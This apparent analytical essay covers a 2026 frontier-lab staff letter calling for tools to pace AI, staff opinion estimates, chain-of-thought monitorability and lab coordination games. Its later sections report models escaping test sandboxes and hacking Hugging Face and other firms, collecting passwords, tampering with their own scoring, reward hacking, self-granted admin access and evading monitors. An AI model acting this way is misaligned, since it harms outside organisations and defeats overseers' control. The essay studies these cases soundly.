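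In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz strongly agreed with that last sentence but defended the version that left it out. He argued that the ambiguity was deliberate, that the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatories, and that the organisers had said about as much as they could without losing important names. His tactical judgement is probably right, but softening the wording so that more people could sign also made each signature somewhat weaker evidence of the signer's views.

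### Who signed, and with whose blessing

Five of Anthropic's founders signed, including Dario Amodei and the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. So did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; its chief research officer, Mark Chen; and Meta's chief scientist for AI, Shengjia Zhao. The most senior signatories from Google were Anca Dragan, a vice president in charge of safety and alignment, and Jasjeet Sekhon, who heads strategy at DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, was on the list within days, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Mowshowitz thought SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was the only company conspicuously missing.

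Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the staff statement. Anthropic said its own research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI was vaguer about timing and said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if development accelerated enough. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement.

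The organisers published the statement on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 names, the figure in the headline of Stan (2026), *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. All but 18 of those people worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta, and 267 signed anonymously. The count reached 1,171 the next day and had passed 1,290 when Notebookcheck published *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. By 2 August, Willison gave it as 1,324. About 86% of those 1,324 people had signed by the end of launch day, so the organisers had presumably collected most of the names privately. Fewer than 200 more people signed during the several days of national news coverage that followed.

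### What the signers want

By the end of the first day, 70 of the signers had left public comments. Leo Gao's call to slow down the race was among the strongest, but a few others were nearly as strong. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, felt "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Luke Bennett, a technical manager at Anthropic, saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager there, pointed out that the industry is trying to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to keep them under control, and called this "an insane and suicidal thing to do".

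Other signers disagreed with them about the current pace. Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, does not believe it is dangerous yet, though he expects that automated research could make it so within a couple of years. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world may never need. She signed because she believed nobody could safely invent such a measure during a crisis. Danny Sawyer of Google gave a similar reason and warned that pacing could do more harm than good. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary but thought it negligent not to have "a plan for *how* we will do it".

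Signers mean different things by "slow down." Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted the industry to move more of its capabilities into safety research, and explained that she did not mean less research and development. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, supported the tools on the condition that the United States keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, worried that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI in a few hands, and signed partly to get work started on better ones.

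On a generous reading, about ten of the 70 commenters want development to go more slowly now. Most of the others want the option of slowing down, more regulation, or more care. The count is rough because some comments are too short to classify (one reads, in full, "Think of all we love"), and someone who doesn't mention an immediate slowdown may still want one. But people who comment probably feel more strongly than people who only sign, so the proportion among all 1,324 signers could easily be lower.

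Two people who had talked to staff gave different accounts of their views. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to "don't want a pause". Six weeks later, Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that many staff desperately want to slow down. Neither gave a number. They may not disagree, since slowing down is different from pausing, and they may know different people.

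### From signatures to shares of staff

Andrew Trask, a machine learning researcher, tried to work out on the evening of 28 July what proportion of each company had signed. He searched the statement's website for each company's name and divided the number of matches by the headcount that LinkedIn showed that day. Mowshowitz reproduced the results:

- Anthropic: 546 of 5,567 (9.8%)
- OpenAI: 350 of 10,473 (3.3%)
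- Google DeepMind: 199 of 10,219 (1.9%)

Together, that is about 4%. The method is crude, but most of its errors are small. A word search can count a signer twice if they also left a comment. A copy of the list from the same day has 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google, and using those counts would lower the three percentages by at most a quarter of a point. The LinkedIn headcounts will also be somewhat wrong, because they depend on what people write in their profiles.

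The Google figure has a worse problem, because Trask divided the number of signers from all of Google by the headcount of Google DeepMind alone. Most of these signers gave their employer as "Google", and they include people outside DeepMind, such as a security executive who works with media companies at Google Cloud. DeepMind's true share must therefore be below 1.9%, but the list doesn't show by how much.

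The headcounts also cover everyone at a company, including sales staff, recruiters and lawyers. Some of these people signed, but the share of researchers who signed is probably higher. If half of Anthropic's employees were technical and only they had signed, almost 20% of the technical staff would be on the list.

None of these percentages is the share of staff who agree with the statement. Suppose that a share *p* of a company's employees agree with it, and that a fraction *r* of those people sign. If nobody else signs, the share of the company that signs is

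signatures = *p* × *r*

Trask measured the left-hand side. Dividing his figure by *r* gives *p*, but nobody knows *r*. The table shows how much *p* depends on *r*.

| If this fraction of those who agree signed | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | impossible | 67% agree | 39% agree |
| 10% | 98% agree | 33% agree | 19% agree |
| 20% | 49% agree | 17% agree | 10% agree |
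| 50% | 20% agree | 7% agree | 4% agree |
| 100% | 10% agree | 3% agree | 2% agree |

A majority of a company's staff agrees only if *r* is less than twice the share of staff who signed. At Anthropic, that requires that fewer than about 20% of the people who agreed signed. The limit is about 7% at OpenAI and 4% at Google DeepMind, or lower without the Google Cloud staff. The later signers raise all these limits slightly. If they were split among the companies in the same proportions as the first signers, the share of Anthropic staff who signed rose to about 11% and the limit to about 22%.

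*r* may also differ between companies. The share of staff who signed was three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI. Anthropic's staff may well be more worried, given why the company was founded, but the same gap would appear if staff at both companies were equally likely to agree and Anthropic's were three times as likely to sign.

### Why someone who agrees might sign or not

Anthropic employees had good reasons to sign the statement. Their chief executive had signed it and the company publicly supported it, so employees who signed were agreeing with their leadership. OpenAI's staff had nearly as much support from theirs, since their chief scientist had signed and Altman said the company had helped with the wording. Anyone still nervous could sign anonymously, as almost a quarter of the first day's signers did. The request was also mild enough that even people with serious doubts about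 slowdowns could accept it.

The calculation also relies on people who disagree not signing, and leadership's approval makes that less certain. Some employees who disagreed may have signed to please a manager or to avoid being the only one on their team who hadn't. If 2% of those who disagreed did this, they could account for as much as two percentage points of Anthropic's 9.8%. There is no evidence that anyone did, but the possibility is a reason not to treat even the raw percentage as a firm minimum for agreement.

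Several things would have kept the number of signatures down. Many employees probably hadn't heard of the statement by the evening when Trask counted. Mowshowitz had the impression that the organisers concentrated on senior people, so ordinary engineers may never have received an invitation. If so, we can infer little about other staff from the many executives and chief scientists who signed. Some people also agree with a petition but never get round to signing it, or doubt that it will achieve anything.

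Some employees who share the worry must also have disliked the remedy. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he was wary of what governments might do with powerful AI. For every signer with such doubts, several colleagues may have had the same doubts and not signed. People who agree with Soares might have refused because they thought the remedy was too weak.

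Fear of the employer is a weaker explanation for not signing *Pacing the Frontier* than for not signing most petitions, at least at the two companies that endorsed it. An earlier letter weakens that explanation further. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon at the time, so signing could have annoyed their managers. Only 521 people from Google and OpenAI had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the end of its first day. The comparison is rough, since the military letter may have circulated for longer and more widely inside Google, but it shows that staff at these companies will sign a less comfortable letter in larger numbers when they care about the subject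 or when enough of them hear of it.

If most Anthropic employees agree with the statement, fewer than one in five of those who agree had signed by the first evening. That is easy to believe, so I think it more likely than not that most of the company agrees. For most staff to agree at OpenAI, fewer than one in 15 of those who agree must have signed, and at Google DeepMind fewer than one in 25. Those rates are possible, particularly if many staff hadn't heard of the statement, but the signatures alone give no good reason to assume them. Agreeing with the statement also means only agreeing that the tools for slowing down should exist. The share of staff who want a slowdown now must be smaller at all three companies, unless a great many people wanted one and refused to sign because the statement didn't ask for it.

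### No public poll asks staff what pace they want

A survey could replace most of this guesswork. If a random sample of 300 Anthropic employees answered an anonymous question about their preferred pace of AI development, the result would probably be within six percentage points of the true share. No such survey is public for any frontier AI company, nor is any internal poll on the subject. Anthropic's March poll of its research teams asked how much more work they got done with AI, not whether they wanted development to slow down.

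AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, comes closest. In 2026 it invited staff at six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to take an anonymous survey it had designed with Coventry University. The questions cover what concerns staff are aware of, how their companies handle them, and what stops people from speaking up. They do not cover how fast staff think AI should be developed, and AIWI has not yet published results. Staff also choose whether to take part, and worried staff may be more likely to do so, which would leave AIWI with its own version of the unknown *r*.

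*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted online in May 2026, proposed a more demanding test: asking staff whether they would stop work on AI capabilities for some months if enough colleagues at every leading lab promised to do the same. A yes would be much stronger evidence of concern than a signature on the July statement, because people who stopped work could lose their jobs and, for some foreign employees, their visas. A low number of yeses would be hard to interpret for the same reason, since people who badly want a slowdown might still feel unable to take the risk. The author was not in a position to run the survey and offered the idea to anyone who was.

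Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier labs and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers that automation would lead to explosive growth. These findings fit the July statement, which is mostly about automated research, and suggest that people inside the labs take the danger more seriously than their peers elsewhere. But 25 interviews can't establish what percentage of any company's staff share the concern or want to slow down, and the researchers disagreed about what anyone should do.

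### What other groups say about the pace of AI

Surveys of AI researchers in general are larger, but they are older and mostly reached people outside the frontier companies. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), reports that respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Unlike with a petition, the team knew whom it had invited and could check who answered. In the journal version, Korzekwa and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates.

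The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because someone who was relaxed about the speed of AI development in 2023 could feel differently now. Its respondents gave only a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, and they answered before AI wrote most of the code at a company like Anthropic.

A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asked AI professionals when the world should build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The safety researchers mostly answered "eventually, but not soon". The industry respondents were more divided, and roughly a third seem to have preferred rapid development. But there were fewer than 20 industry respondents, and they could have worked at any company that uses AI. The result is too weak to support a claim about frontier labs,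 though it is a reminder that worried safety researchers may not be typical of their colleagues.

Agreement rises sharply when the question is conditional. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for how labs could stop together, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Almost anyone can accept that, because each respondent decides what "sufficiently dangerous" means. The July statement also leaves its condition open to interpretation, which is one more reason to expect many more staff to agree with it than want to slow down today.

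Pew Research Center asked US adults directly about the speed of AI in February 2026, and 63% said it was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% weren't sure (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In an Economist/YouGov poll that May, 71% said AI development was moving too fast. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) connects this result with worries about jobs and the economy. Most respondents have never seen an unreleased model, and many may be thinking more about their jobs than about controlling superintelligence.

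Pew's 63% comes from asking people their opinion, whereas Anthropic's 9.8% counts only employees who signed the statement, which made a different claim from the one Pew asked about. The two figures therefore don't show that the public is six times as worried as the staff. If 63% of Anthropic's employees agreed with the statement, about 16% of them would have had to sign to produce Trask's figure. The equivalent rate would be about 5% at OpenAI and 3% at Google DeepMind. Those rates are plausible for the first day of a petition, but so are rates several times higher, which would mean that agreement among the staff was much rarer than concern among the public.

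## The technical reasons insiders give for slowing down

AI company staff who think AI is moving too fast often give a technical reason, which is that their companies are getting worse at checking whether a new model is safe. Jakub Pachocki, who leads research at OpenAI, gave perhaps the most complete version of this argument in his September essay, *An Alien Mind*. He isn't against building more powerful AI, which OpenAI is trying to do, but he says the checking method it relied on most is weakening.

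### Pachocki's argument

The argument starts with computing power. Pachocki writes that AI becomes more capable as companies train it on larger computers, and that OpenAI has understood this since about 2017. He sees most new algorithms as discoveries made along the way. Nobody designs the resulting system's abilities. Training repeats one simple mathematical adjustment an enormous number of times, and researchers then study the product much as neuroscientists study a brain. The results sometimes surprise even the people who carry out the largest training runs.

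A company can therefore make a model stronger without understanding what it has made, and it must also train the model to behave well. Pachocki describes two main ways to do this, each with a weakness. In the first, a grader, usually another AI, compares the model's actions with written principles during reinforcement learning and rewards it for following them. This works well on average, but it depends on the training having covered similar situations. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, they followed a rule against manipulating people but still broke into computers, even though OpenAI had taught them not to in other settings.

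The second way draws on what the model learned from human writing in pretraining, for instance by steering it towards the better-behaved parts of that material. The danger is that if the company later trains the model hard to achieve very difficult objectives, the model can learn to distort its well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves them.

Both weaknesses are failures of generalisation, a model's ability to apply what it learned in training to situations unlike those it was trained on. The problem grows as models improve, because smarter models work on more abstract problems and in less familiar surroundings, often alongside other AIs. Pachocki says no satisfactory theory predicts how a model will generalise, and he doubts anyone can develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Until then, researchers have to watch what their models do, so he considers the ability to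 test alignment arguably more important than the alignment methods themselves.

OpenAI has relied mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, to detect bad intentions or behaviour. The company's evaluations show that this monitoring is becoming less reliable. Pachocki thinks scaling "has to be constrained by our confidence in safety", so he concludes that no lab can responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer.

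Most of these steps are hard to dispute, but the last one depends on how much monitoring would be enough and how long "much longer" is, and Pachocki specifies neither. Someone could accept everything else in the essay and still think the companies can safely train one or two more generations of models before slowing down. The argument also implies that a slowdown helps only if companies spend the time on alignment and monitoring, because waiting alone improves neither.

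### Why a model's reasoning is getting harder to read

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and answers. For example, a model that cheats on a programming task may produce code that looks fine, but it may have written about the shortcut in its reasoning.

The method works best if training gives the model no reason to hide anything, so OpenAI tries to reward only the result of the reasoning. If it punished suspicious thoughts, a model might learn to stop writing them down and cheat anyway. Pachocki says that OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to avoid future pressure to tidy it up. A company can also break this rule by accident. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that misconfigured software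 had caused a fraction of its training runs to train on the model's chain of thought.

Researchers knew early on that the method might not last. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), called it promising but possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Pachocki was a co-author, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. Fourteen months later, he gave three causes for its decline:

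- Models now mix their reasoning with using tools and talking to people and other AIs. Companies have to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and at manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all, and a monitor can't read what a model never wrote.

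OpenAI's research on the second cause has become less reassuring. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their chains of thought, and that more training after pretraining quickly made them worse at it. This was reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't disguise it. But in November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. Both findings could be true, because the effect may depend on the kind of training.

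The third cause is probably the hardest to avoid. The November study found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing anything down. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and pretraining is designed to lower it. Ordinary progress therefore weakens the check, even at a company that never trains on a chain of thought. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor as it scales them up, though it admitted that it had measured only two imperfect proxies for monitorability.

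The decline was already visible in Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's report of "a substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. OpenAI's safety overview added that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. But these findings came mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. It thought the risk might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, a long and complicated attack would still produce plenty of reasoning for a monitor to read.

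Mowshowitz found the situation alarming, but wrote that leaks about changes to Astra's design had briefly made it look even worse than it was. In his account, Pachocki hurried to correct the misunderstanding because it might have started a race to the bottom on monitorability. That fear seems reasonable, since a company has less reason to keep its own models' reasoning readable if it believes its rivals have given up on doing so.

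The decline may also be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its answer. They measure this by mutual information, which for a chain of thought *C* and an output *Y* is

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here H(Y) is a reader's uncertainty about the output before seeing the reasoning, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty afterwards. If the reasoning has nothing to do with the answer, the two are equal and the model gets no reward. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less readable for different reasons, such as training against a monitor. It does put training pressure on the reasoning, which OpenAI has tried to avoid, but that pressure pushes the model to reveal more. It isn't yet clear whether the method would work on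 a model like Astra, and finding out would take some of the time that worried staff are asking for.

### Automated research makes the problem urgent

Pachocki is worried about weaker monitoring because he expects the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. If a new generation of models arrived every five years, the problem would be serious but perhaps manageable. But each new model needs new safety checks, and the people who do them won't speed up as much as the research does. People would also understand the models doing that research less well. Pachocki writes that the hard part of automating AI research is doing it "in a way that keeps people a part of the continued improvement process".

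Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026), which drew on a securities filing. Each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Neither figure is strong evidence of research progress, because a company can write a lot of code without discovering anything.

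In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, so the exact figure isn't very reliable. But even if the true share in August was half as large, it would have grown more than tenfold in six months.

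In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave two models the harder task of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew about the method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

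These results are fairly consistent. Models can carry out much of the research that people plan, but in this test they were poor at coming up with an important new idea. That is evidence against an intelligence explosion already under way, but research could still be speeding up, because much of it consists of carrying out experiments. Epoch also found that the models' write-ups overstated their results. This is a bad sign for companies that hope to hand alignment research to AI, since overstating how well a safety method works could do more harm than overstating a gain in performance.

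Anthropic has already had trouble checking its training fast enough. Reinforcement learning uses "environments", which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. A badly built one may reward cheating or be impossible to complete without it. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments "faster than our systems could vet them". In April it froze changes to them for roughly a month. During the freeze it flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, and reinstated those only after fixing them. In February it had also discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, partly because the model had begun writing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one.

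To find out how much harm such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It would also tamper with its own scoring, and would give advice on building biological weapons when a grader rewarded that. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations.

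This is some of the best evidence that speed itself makes models less safe. The more common argument, that capable models are dangerous, would hold even if companies took 50 years to build them. Anthropic's experience suggests that a company building training tasks in a hurry can teach its models to cheat, and that spending a month checking those tasks helps.

### When models under test entered real companies' systems

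In 2026 several companies learned that models they were testing for hacking ability had broken into computers belonging to other organisations. OpenAI's case was the largest. Reports place it anywhere from May to August, because the agents' behaviour, its discovery and the full investigation were spread over those months. OpenAI also disclosed a smaller incident just one day before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In that one, it had paused an unreleased model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The companies' own reports give these dates:

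| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems. Anthropic finds out in August. |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed first takes place. |
| 12 May | An OpenAI agent leaves a first message for other agents during training. |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using a message board and reaching the internet. |
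| 10–12 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects unusual activity and connects it to Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models did it. |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents of its own. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish full reports. |

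The OpenAI agents were taking a hacking test that should have been sealed off from the internet, and they searched other people's systems for the answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident were among those 198. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

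Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but believed that the test also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the hacking was "clearly unethical". Others stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access for the group.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It blamed cheating, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents that adopted goals from one another. The company also blamed its own response. The team that saw the message board in late May had not made its significance clear to the leaders who handled a related outage in early July, and OpenAI had not been running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted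 staff more than a day before the break-in, although by then it had used hindsight to improve its monitoring.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. The three cases it found had a simpler cause. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had apparently thought it was attacking a simulation.

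In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement. It now thought the models had been reckless and had shown biased reasoning by explaining away signs that the systems were real. The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. When researchers reran parts of that test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model became more likely to mention real harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped by itself in the original incident, but it usually continued when researchers reran that incident.

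Anthropic's revision exposes a problem with chain-of-thought monitoring that is not among Pachocki's three causes. Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's extensive but misleading reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore less useful when that reasoning has led the model to a mistake. Companies have other defences, since monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

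Other developers had similar cases. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

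Not everyone thinks we can learn much about alignment from these incidents. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar described OpenAI's case as more about containment than about an attacker, and thought that ordinary security practice still decides the outcome. He is largely right about Anthropic's cases, which the company believes would not have happened in properly isolated environments. He is less convincing about OpenAI's, because the company had tested that environment and its agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. Better isolation will help, but a company that relies on it alone needs to find every flaw before its models do.

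Staff cite the incidents because several steps of Pachocki's argument happened in them at once. Good behaviour learned in training did not carry over to a strange situation, the monitors were not running, and people understood the early signs too late. One of the outside investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". The first claim is easier to support than the second, because the attack led several companies to look for other incidents and they found them, which is a reason to expect more warnings.

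### The case for continuing quickly

Pachocki thinks the best argument against slowing down is the need to defend against cyberattacks. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, and OpenAI expects that many models from other developers, including ones anyone can download, will soon be as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. The companies with the strongest models therefore have a short time to help secure hospitals, banks and power grids before criminals have the same tools. If they slow down and others don't, they waste their lead. Some evidence already suggests that such models help defenders. OpenAI (2026) said that its models found further flaws in the software involved during a review of the incident, and that it reported them to the supplier.

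Hugging Face's experience supports only part of this argument. When its staff tried to analyse the attack, commercial models' usage rules blocked them, so they turned to an open model they could run themselves. They complained that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy", according to The Record. They lacked permission to use existing models, and OpenAI fixed that by giving them access, without training anything stronger. The attacker was also a leading developer's own model in a test, so a race to build better defences can produce the attacks that people need defending from. Pachocki himself warns that defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

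A second argument is that alignment research needs better models. Some of its most useful methods came out of work on capabilities. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, didn't exist in its present form until there were reasoning models. Newer models also behave better in some important tests, so stopping development in June would have left developers with worse-behaved ones. In an OpenAI test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. In Anthropic's version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

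This is a strong argument against stopping permanently, but a weaker one against slowing down. The newer models did well on tests that their developers wrote after learning what had gone wrong, and the next failure may be of a different kind. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests gave it no warning about Mythos 5. Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor, so OpenAI has less insight into why it scored so well. In July, another internal model from the same family as Astra gave itself administrator access to OpenAI's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Much of the work that improved the models, such as fixing faulty training environments, depended more on time than on a stronger model.

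Delay would also have a human cost. Pachocki hopes that aligned AI will develop new therapies and bring broad material abundance, and people who are ill now can't wait indefinitely for either. A simple calculation shows what this objection depends on. Let *D* be the number of people who die because a slowdown postpones those benefits, *N* the number who would die in a catastrophe, and *Δp* the amount by which the slowdown lowers the chance of that catastrophe. Counting only lives, the slowdown is worthwhile if

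Δp × N > D

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths and that a slowdown delays this by a year, so that six million more people die. Human extinction would kill about eight billion people, so the slowdown would need to lower the chance of extinction by only 0.075 percentage points to offset those deaths. That is a small reduction for anyone who accepts Evan Hubinger's estimate that the chance is more than 10%. But a slowdown that only moved research to less careful companies might delay the benefits without lowering the risk at all. The calculation therefore supports a slowdown only if it would lower the risk enough, which depends on companies and governments as much as on AI.

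Sceptics such as Gary Marcus and Cal Newport doubt that AI will escape human control and kill everyone. The incidents give their doubts some support, since Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to escape oversight, and OpenAI's agents often interfered with each other.

But the OpenAI agents that collected passwords for the group show that a model can act far outside its task without any plan to take over. They were also weaker than the models companies are training now. None of this makes human extinction likely, but the technical case for slowing down doesn't depend on that. If companies can't predict how a model will behave in an unfamiliar situation, they have a good reason to wait before building a stronger one, even if the worst it would do is break into a hospital's computers.

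## Why companies say they cannot slow down alone

A company may have good technical reasons to wait but still expect its rivals to continue. In Anthropic's June 2026 report, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that slowing AI development worldwide would "likely be a good thing", if anyone could do it effectively. But a slowdown that only let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. A pause by one lab would mostly change which lab was ahead.

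A joint pause would work only if several well-funded labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions and each could check that the others had stopped. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," Favaro and Clark wrote. A silo has one purpose, but a data centre that trains a new model can look much like one that serves customers. The labs would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Countries have verified arms treaties, but the inspections and trust took decades to build. According to an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic still understated the barriers.

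Pachocki gives a similar reason for OpenAI's work on automating AI research, which he calls "the only way to remain at the frontier". He adds that he isn't saying the whole research community should greatly speed up. OpenAI reasoned the same way around 2017, when it sought far more computing power because it thought only a company at the frontier could influence how AI turned out.

Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have suggested that they would slow down if others did. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Amodei said there that he would prefer a slower timeline, and that he and Hassabis could work something out if they didn't also have to worry about China. In his September essay on pacing, Amodei promised to take only one step alone, which was to let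 outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. His proposed limits on the rate of progress depend on other companies joining.

### Two games with different answers

Economists study choices like this with simple games. Suppose two companies each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. Each outcome gives each company an invented score, and higher is better.

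| Outcome for one company | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 4 |
| It races and its rival slows down | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It slows down and its rival races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company scores higher by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival slows down, the company scores 4 by racing instead of 3, and if the rival races, the company scores 2 by racing instead of 1. Both companies therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed down. Promises don't help, because a company that believed its rival's promise would still score higher by breaking its own.

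The assurance game swaps the top two scores. Here a company would rather slow down together than race alone, perhaps because it thinks racing is dangerous even for the winner. Its best choice now depends on what it expects the rival to do. If *q* is the chance that the rival slows down, the average scores are

slowing down: 4q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 3q

racing: 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q

Slowing down pays more when *q* is greater than one half.

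More rivals make this much harder. Suppose there are four, they decide independently, and the slowdown fails if even one keeps racing. The chance that all four slow down is *q*⁴, so each must be more than about 84% likely to slow down for that chance to exceed 50%. A company that was 80% sure of each rival would still race, because the chance of all four slowing down would be only 41%. Anton Leicht makes a similar point about the AI industry in Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, where he says that if one major developer refuses to join, "we still face almost as much risk". The 84% threshold is probably too strict, though, because companies watch each other and one that slows down may encourage the rest, and if all four always made the same choice, the threshold would return to 50%.

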